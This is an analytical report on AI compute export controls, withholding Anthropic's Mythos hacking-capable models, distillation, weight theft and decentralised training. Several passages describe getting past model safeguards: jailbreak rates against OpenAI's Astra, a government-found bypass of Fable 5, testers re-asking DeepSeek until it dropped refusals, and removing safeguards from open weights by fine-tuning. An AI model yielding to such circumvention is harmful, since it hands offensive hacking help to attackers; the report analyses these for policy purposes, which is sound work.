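The computing power that Chinese developers rent overseas is unusually easy to find. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and most of the rest is at one site in Indonesia. Together, the Johor and Indonesian sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. An agency that wanted to stop large-scale renting could start with a few landlords, although there may be sites Epoch AI doesn't know about.

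Smuggling is harder to measure, but it has clearly been large. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation in the United States, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Will DePue, who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can get only by renting or smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions that Blackwell Ultra chips had recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

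Legal imports could have been much larger. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have nearly doubled the compute Chinese companies had abroad. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The Chinese government itself keeps H200s out of China. Many are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong, so it could ease a shortage quickly by letting them in.

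### How long the rule might delay Chinese developers

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect in months of compute delay. If Chinese companies would have reached a certain amount of compute in March without the rule but reach it in June with it, the delay is three months. The model counts chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad.

The largest unknown is how much rented compute the rule will stop. That depends on what the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much compute is rented despite the rule. Each additional ten percentage points stopped adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay China by five or six months, and stopping all of it by nearly a year.

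A simpler calculation shows where such figures come from. If a country loses a third of its compute overnight and the remainder doubles every year (an assumed rate), it needs about seven months to recover. If doubling takes eighteen months, recovery takes ten and a half. So the same rule causes a longer delay when the other side has trouble making its own chips.

ChinaTalk's model covers compute, not capability. ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be narrower, because followers can learn from leaders' work, train on the outputs of their models or steal the weights. Better algorithms also shorten the delay. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and Chinese developers get the full benefit, losing a third of their compute sets them back by less than three months instead of seven. They would still have less compute to serve customers, and the limit of 760 H100s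 is low enough to affect large inference clusters as well as training. The rule may therefore work better as a limit on volume than as a delay.

All of this assumes the rule is enforced as written. The exemption for recommender systems could become very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and someone would have to check that the chips it rents for them are used for nothing else.

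Commerce may also be unwilling to enforce the controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council had the rule written, and critics accuse Commerce of stalling a crackdown on diverted chips. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS. It added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to its list of restricted companies on 23 November, after the affair became public. However, several bills to tighten the controls are before Congress, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are.

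Some companies have reacted without waiting for BIS. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle dropped a deal in early November, before the rule came out, because American officials had objected. Tencent would reportedly have rented 100,000 chips for five years. A provider that needs the US government's goodwill may therefore give up Chinese customers even where the law still allows it to keep them. Smaller providers with no other business in the United States have less reason to do so. One consultant told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might now lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

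### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group looks further ahead, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, Trump treats access to chips as something to trade, and Chinese companies may rent American compute, but only from the big American cloud providers. In its second, the United States strictly enforces the rules on renting and smuggling and revokes the licences for H200s. Each scenario has two versions, depending on how well China does at making its own chips.

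The table gives the American advantage as a multiple of China's compute. The months in brackets are a rough conversion and not Rhodium's. They show how far behind China would be if its developers had equally good algorithms, used the same share of their compute for the largest training run, and copied nothing. The conversion uses Forethought's estimate that the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold each year.

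| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in access | 7× (10 months) | 5× (8 months) | 3× (6 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12× (13 months) | 17× (15 months) | 5× (8 months) |

By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. If China's production stays weak, strict US enforcement raises the American advantage from 5× to 17×, but strong Chinese production would bring it back down to 5× even under strict enforcement.

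By this conversion, raising the advantage from 3× to 17× adds only about nine months of delay, because each doubling adds less than four. Each month would matter more if AI systems soon took over AI research, and the delay would be longer if effective compute grew more slowly.

Rhodium thinks US policy will most likely be inconsistent, with fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives on the White House keeping the United States from committing to either scenario. Beijing would meanwhile keep building its own industry.

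### Whether controls build up China's chip industry

Opponents of the controls say that the controls will eventually destroy the advantage they rely on. As long as Chinese companies can get Nvidia's chips, most will prefer them, because Nvidia's hardware is faster and their engineers already know its software. If they can't, they have to buy from Huawei, which then earns the money to improve its chips, while its customers find and fix the faults in its software. After a few years, China has a chip industry that no American agency can cut off and that can also sell to other countries. On this view, a country can use this kind of control only once, and the United States is using it for a delay of several months.

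Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, according to figures from the broker Everbright Securities reported by the Hindustan Times. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the new restrictions will lead the company to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors.

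Market share is a poor measure of capacity. If all foreign supply stopped tomorrow, Chinese chipmakers' share of the Chinese market would rise to 100% even if they made no more chips than before. Their output is a better guide to how far China is from replacing the foreign chips it might lose, and that output is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

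China makes too few processors and too little memory. SMIC, the state-backed company that makes Huawei's processors, cannot make the most advanced kinds, and it is expanding slowly because it has trouble getting high-end tools. CXMT, China's leading hope for high-bandwidth memory, has begun making HBM3, which its South Korean rivals were shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of what CXMT produces is usable.

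These problems weaken the objection in the short run. Customers in China already compete for the best domestic chips, with the largest companies first in line, so Huawei is limited by how many chips it can make rather than by a lack of buyers. Restricting Nvidia adds demand, which cannot quickly produce more lithography machines. That demand can pay for research and new factories, but these may take years to have an effect. The objection is therefore weaker against the controls on chip-making equipment than against the controls on chips, because the equipment controls limit the expansion that the objection predicts.

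The memory figure could also change quickly. If CXMT learned to make three-fifths of its output usable, it would triple its supply without a new factory, and manufacturers usually learn this by producing in volume. That is a reason to expect fast Chinese progress, but the same manufacturers have been working on these problems for years, which is a reason to expect slow progress.

The November rule puts more pressure on SMIC. Some "Chinese" chips are made in foreign factories, which Chinese designers could use because the factory itself could certify that a chip was not restricted. The rule no longer allows this. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and several phone makers, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. Designers who lose access to TSMC will want to use SMIC's factories, where capacity is already scarce.

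The objection that US controls push China toward self-reliance also holds only if China would not pursue self-reliance anyway. When Washington offered H200 chips, the Chinese government refused to let them in to protect domestic producers, which suggests that China would pursue it regardless. Selling China more chips may therefore not keep it dependent on US suppliers, because the Chinese government can decide how dependent its companies become.

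Rhodium's figures provide a rough test of the objection. Suppose it is entirely right, so that strict enforcement leads to strong Chinese production and leniency to weak production. The American advantage in 2030 is then 5× either way, and strict enforcement still gives the United States the larger lead in 2027. Controls would backfire on this measure only if they raised Chinese production by even more than Rhodium's optimistic scenario allows. The objection is stronger for the years after 2030, because a China that makes its own chips can keep adding computing power whatever Washington does, while the United States could later cut off a China that rents American chips.

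### Whether Chinese models are falling behind

According to the Hindustan Times, Chinese developers have for some time been only about six months behind American ones. They have perhaps a sixth of the compute, which corresponds to a lag of about nine months on the conversion used for Rhodium's scenarios. The difference is small enough that it may only reflect imprecise estimates, but a shorter lag is what one would expect if Chinese developers learn from American models as well as from their own research.

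So four years of controls have not stopped Chinese developers from reaching the level American developers had reached a year or so earlier. The controls may still have had a large effect, since nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without them, and they might well be level or ahead.

In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Since the November rule, forecasts for China have become more pessimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, says the lag could reach nine months. Lin reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects the gap to widen in the near term.

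There are some early signs that US restrictions are slowing Chinese developers. Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is late, according to Reuters. One source told the agency that the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow.

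The rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its original date. Most of the training for a model due in November would have been done before the rule took effect on the 19th, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers for another 90 days while they sought licences. Zhipu may simply have had technical problems. The estimate for Moonshot came from someone close to the company who was warning about a worst case, and Tencent's is a forecast by its own management. Chinese executives might want to prepare investors for bad results, or to persuade Beijing to let in more H200s.

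American developers began to act against distillation at about the same time. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, to train on Claude's outputs without permission. OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to a similar effort. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model improved through distillation and attributes the gains to changes in the model's design. If Chinese models fall behind in early 2027, losing rented chips and losing good training data will both be plausible explanations.

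The controls will probably hurt small Chinese developers more than large ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. A Morningstar analyst told the Hindustan Times that stalling would threaten their existence. A delay that a large company could survive might therefore permanently remove a small one from the frontier, and its engineers could move to larger companies or leave the country.

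### What to look for in 2027

Comparing the developers should help separate some of these explanations, because they get their computing power from different sources. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware. If the rule works, Moonshot and Alibaba should slip further behind their previous schedules than Zhipu and DeepSeek do. If all four slip about equally, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the loss of American models' outputs to train on.

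Which models arrive late will also help identify the cause. Chan expects measures against distillation to affect mainly the smaller updates between major releases, because those depend on further training with data from other models. A shortage of rented chips should affect mainly the flagship models, which need very large training runs on text. If updates remain regular but flagships are late or disappointing, that would suggest a shortage of compute.

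Licensing decisions will be the first evidence of whether the rule is serious. By 17 February 2027, operators in Johor must have a licence, stop serving their Chinese customers above the limit, or qualify for the recommender exemption. If BIS approves most requests, or accepts that much of the computing at those sites is used only to recommend videos, Chinese developers will have lost little, and their progress in 2027 won't be evidence of what happens when they are denied chips. The same would be true if they moved to data centres in Virginia. Researchers can check part of this from outside by tracking who occupies the Johor sites and whether new sites appear in countries that had none.

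If strict enforcement took away most of Chinese developers' rented chips and their lag still stayed near six months through 2027, that would be strong evidence that they can compensate with better algorithms, copying and domestic hardware. If the lag instead grew to nine months or a year, mainly among the developers who had rented the most, that would support the view that control delays others. No result in 2027 could show that control permanently limits what others can build, because a two-year delay and a permanent limit would look the same after one year.

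How long any delay lasts will depend on Chinese chip production. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan's main test is the quality of models that Chinese developers train entirely on Chinese chips. A frontier-level model trained this way would show that the hardware works, but not that China has enough of it. The main indicators of supply are SMIC's output of advanced processors and the share of CXMT's memory that is usable.

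## Whether withholding a model keeps its capabilities from others

If a developer keeps a powerful model to itself, others have to build their own, copy what they can or do without. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it considered the model too good at breaking into computer systems to sell to everyone. Several organisations tested that model and its rivals over the following months, so outsiders can estimate how long the capability stayed exclusive.

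### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner did not intend. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both than earlier models. In the announcement Willison quoted, the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

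The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the model independently. Some of its tests are short exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

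A longer test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

This simulated attack was easier than a real one because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defences.

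Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. The organisations were supposed to repair their software before anyone else had a similar model, which is the kind of preparation Toner had in mind when she wrote about an adaptation buffer.

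In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120, and the White House objected. The Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic's Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, says officials were concerned about security. Some also feared that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the additional organisations without hampering the government's use of the model. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint."

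According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House had no specific legal power to block the expansion, so Anthropic could in theory have ignored its objection. Anthropic waited about a month and then, after working with the government, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The objection seems to have delayed wider access without reducing it.

By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. The head start therefore protected people only from flaws that were repaired on their computers in time.

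### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. Its GPT-5.5, which went on general sale, also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. But AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version. The version that Anthropic's partners received completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network that no other model had completed, in 3 of 10.

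Ten attempts are too few to show that either difference is real. AISI's short exercises also cannot show which model is more capable, because both models did nearly perfectly on the longest of them.

Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in a broader comparison. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). This suggests that Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by around four months, although the ranges overlap.

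It is less clear that Mythos Preview was ahead at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools.

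Open-weight models took longer to catch up than OpenAI did. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. To measure the gap, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short exercises, ranging from novice to expert level, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well.

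| Open-weight model | Closest match on short exercises | Lag | Closest match on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline lag of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the long attack. AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns against applying the result beyond hacking.

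If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI does not predict this, and says it cannot tell from its results whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Every closed model in the table was also on general sale, so other developers could use it and study its answers, which they could not do with Mythos Preview.

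The later evidence is mixed. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, which averaged about 76%, and could not complete the hardest levels. GLM-5.3, however, broke into recent versions of Firefox in the offline test described earlier. Open-weight models can already write some serious exploits, but nobody has shown that they match the April version of Mythos Preview.

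### Selling a model while withholding its most dangerous skills

Withholding a model entirely also denies people its harmless uses and costs the developer sales. As a compromise, in June Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse and gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

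OpenAI did much the same in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a stronger claim than AISI was willing to make about Mythos Preview five months earlier, but it is OpenAI's assessment of its own model.

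Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra will review and repair code but refuses to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. The testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them to Fortune (2026).

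OpenAI plans to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak. It has a commercial reason to do so, because it regards defensive security as an important source of revenue. It also argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers get similar tools.

Under this arrangement, anyone who gets past the safeguards can use the dangerous skill. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got through this layer of protection, though OpenAI also monitors users and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model impossible to trick.

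That weakness apparently prompted a US order on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. The government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. It argued that the method revealed only minor, known flaws, which other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass.

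Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so its account is not neutral. But if that account is right, the order stopped people from getting something from Anthropic that they could still buy from OpenAI. Two weeks later, the government let some American companies use Mythos again, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

### Rivals that develop the capability themselves

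A company can withhold its own model but cannot stop a rival from training another. The rival's model may gain dangerous skills without the rival aiming for them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview was good at hacking because it was good at understanding and changing complex software. Every leading developer wants its models to have that ability, so any company that keeps improving its coding models will probably make them better at hacking too.

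In February AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Developing a withheld capability independently takes more computing power than any other way of obtaining it, since the rival has to train a frontier model. Control over chips can delay this, but the companies most likely to succeed already have the chips. In this case, the first to succeed was another American company, which no export rule was meant to stop. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted models for hacking. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 76% for its newest restricted model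 on a test of complete attacks, and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. The two scores are not directly comparable, because each company's models faced different tasks.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to answer in the same way. The answers are examples that would otherwise take experts or long experiments to produce. They are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn to imitate the steps as well as the result.

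Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 complaints about Chinese developers, described earlier, concern distillation. OpenAI said it disrupted an attempt to extract reasoning that it hides from users. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation, and Lin reports no answer from Zhipu. Distillation is not limited to Chinese developers. Transformer reports that Elon Musk seemingly admitted in court that xAI distils OpenAI's models.

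None of this establishes how much distillation contributes. The accusers can see suspicious requests but not what the other company did with the answers. They also have a commercial interest in presenting rivals as copyists, while the accused have as much reason to play distillation down. If Chan is right that distillation matters mainly for the smaller updates between major releases, it does little to reduce the computing power needed for a new flagship model.

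Distillation can pass on only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's outputs. To distil Mythos Preview, a developer would have needed an account at one of about fifty organisations, where many unusual requests would have been easy to notice. A model on general sale that refuses to write exploits also provides few examples to imitate. This may help explain Kimi K3's poor results on the Chrome flaws, for which The Decoder also mentions distillation as a possible reason. If so, withholding a particular skill keeps it from imitators for longer than the general lag suggests. But Kimi K3 may instead have had too little training of its own on such tasks, and one model's results are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

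### Published and stolen weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights gets all of its capabilities and needs only enough chips to run it. People usually obtain weights because a developer publishes them, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2. There are good reasons to value open weights. People can run the model without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it.

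The same independence makes publication irreversible. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, Anthropic could comply by switching the model off for everyone. Zhipu cannot do that with GLM-5.2, because the copies are on other people's machines and their owners can pass them on. It also cannot watch for misuse or ban a customer. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, such as refusing harmful requests, and users can often remove them with a little more training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused an exercise, AISI's testers got it to comply without retraining it, by asking again a few times.

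A thief who copied the weights would be in the same position, except that theft may give the model to only one party, which could keep it secret, and the developer might not notice the theft. Sixteen H100s would probably be enough to run the stolen model if it were no larger than the biggest open ones. The thief would avoid the entire cost of training and much of the delay that chip controls are supposed to cause.

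Stealing access to a model is less serious than stealing its weights, because as long as the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can shut intruders out and check its records to see what they did. According to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Restricting access to about fifty approved organisations therefore did not keep strangers out for even a day.

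### What a user loses and what a developer loses

Refusing access to a model affects someone who uses models differently from someone who builds them. The user loses the capability immediately, as Anthropic's customers did on 12 June, and then looks for a substitute. If another company sells something similar, the user may lose only a few days of work. If every company refuses, the user can still use an open-weight model, which is 4 to 7 months behind on AISI's figures for hacking.

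A developer cut off from another company's model loses less at first, because it still has its own chips, staff and weights. But it can no longer buy the model's help with programming and research, or collect its answers as training data. Over time, this could slow the developer down, by an amount that depends on how much it relied on the model.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, is a case of both. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because SpaceX had bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. As a user, Cursor would lose one supplier. It could offer its customers other models, and those who insisted on OpenAI's could go to OpenAI directly.

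SpaceX also owns xAI, which trains its Grok models on its own chips. OpenAI's decision does not affect those chips or the weights of any Grok model. At most, it removes one possible source of OpenAI's answers, which a competitor has found useful, going by Musk's testimony. So OpenAI can make Cursor worse for a while, but it cannot stop SpaceX from building a model as good as OpenAI's. Only someone who controlled SpaceX's chip supply would have much influence over that.

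### Where computing power still limits others

Computing power still limits what people can do once they have a model, because each attempt at a task takes chips and time. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at its long simulated attacks. The table shows AISI's estimates of what one such attempt costs at the developers' advertised prices, and how many attempts $10,000 would buy.

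| Model | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | About 118 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | About 217 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | About 8,400 |

These amounts would not deter a criminal group. Extra attempts can also make up for a weaker model. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

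*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

GPT-5.5 succeeded 3 times in 10 on The Last Ones, so it would need nine attempts to have at least a 95% chance of one success. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times in 10 and would need four. Someone with the weaker model could therefore get the same result with a little over twice the computing. This assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not if the first failure alerts a defender. Repetition also does not help with a task that the model can never do. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the cheapest model in the table but made the least progress.

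The volume limit most affects people who want to work at a large scale. An attacker would need thousands of times as much computing to break into thousands of organisations at once as to break into one. The limit affects defenders even more, because they have to search all of their software, while an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The officials who worried about adding 70 customers to Project Glasswing feared that Anthropic itself faced a volume limit, though Anthropic denied this.

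Falling prices weaken the limit for everyone. Anthropic charged Glasswing partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. By November it was selling the stronger Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations for $8 and $40, less than a third of the earlier prices.

Having few chips can also make each copy of a model less capable. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further through the simulated attack the more tokens it could use, up to the limit of 100 million, and that newer models gained most from extra tokens. Two people with identical weights may therefore get different results on a hard problem, because one has enough chips to run the model on it for much longer. That gives whoever controls large data centres an advantage even over someone who has stolen their best model. The advantage is small for tasks that need few tokens, such as exploiting a simple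 flaw in a school's neglected server.

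## Whether training can move out of large data centres

A government can find a frontier training run fairly easily as long as the run needs a single site with the power supply of a small city. This would be much harder if people could do the same work on scattered machines joined by the internet. Several groups already train models this way, but with about a thousandth of the computing that went into Grok 4.

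### Why frontier training has needed one site

When thousands of chips train a model together, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results so that they all start the next batch with the same weights. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips exchange updates several times a second, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. Internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to *Decentralized Training Looms*, a post by Pluralis, a start-up that wants to train models over the internet.

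Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 over typical home internet connections would have taken about 5,000 years if every update were sent in full. The model has 671 billion weights, and a full update takes 32 bits for each. At a typical upload speed of about 60 megabits a second, sending one update and receiving the combined result would take about eight days, and the training run needed about 235,000 updates.

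### How low-communication training works

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same complete copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own share of the data, for *H* steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The sites average these differences:

Δ = average over all sites of (weights at the start − weights after *H* steps)

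They use Δ, along with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model, then start the next round from the updated model. Since they communicate once every *H* steps instead of at every step, they send *H* times less data. DiLoCo raised *H* to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

Developers can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights that about twenty participants trained together over the internet, communicating every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes to the weights, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 for its position. It kept the rest and added them to its next set of changes. Each block therefore took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Communicating only once every 30 steps raised the total saving to about 4,400-fold. Over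 those 30 steps, each participant sent about 2 gigabytes, compared with 8.6 terabytes in ordinary training.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training almost 95% of the time. The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Uploading 2 gigabytes at 110 megabits a second takes nearly two and a half minutes, and each peer also had to download everyone else's summaries. Doing both in 70 seconds would require about 4 gigabits a second, so the peers probably had much faster connections than a household does.

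Training copies of a model separately for long stretches can make the final model worse, because the copies diverge. Epoch AI infers from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a third. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Google's newer results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, split training among eight groups of chips and got about the same test scores as with ordinary training, for models of up to 9 billion weights. But eight groups are far fewer than 10,000, and test scores can hide small differences in quality.

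### Runs spread over a few company sites

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, recommend separate names for two kinds of training that people often confuse. They call training "distributed" when one organisation runs it across several distant sites, and "decentralised" when many parties contribute computing power without a central coordinator.

Large companies already train some models across more than one data centre, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. They do this mainly because it is easier to get one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

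The new methods also help when chips fail. In a very large cluster some chip is always failing, and with ordinary methods one failure can hold up all the others. In Google's system, a central program collects summaries from whichever groups of chips are ready and doesn't wait for the rest. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure about every half a minute. Google's system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that could also keep running with fewer chips. Google's system could also combine two generations of the company's chips that ran at different speeds.

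Splitting training across linked sites does not take computing power away from whoever controls it now. Each of the dozen sites in Epoch AI's example would still draw more than 800 megawatts, and the same few companies would own them. The main effect is to help the largest companies grow despite local power shortages, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to strengthen those companies' lead. A rule on training would, however, have to count linked sites together, as the American rule on rented computing does.

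### The largest runs over the internet

Decentralised training could weaken control over computing power, because its participants may be small, numerous and spread across many countries. The table lists the best-documented runs, with compute estimated by the usual rule of about six operations per weight for each token of text.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants |
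|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14, each with 8 H100s |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved by the organisers |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | About 20 at a time, each with 8 B200s |

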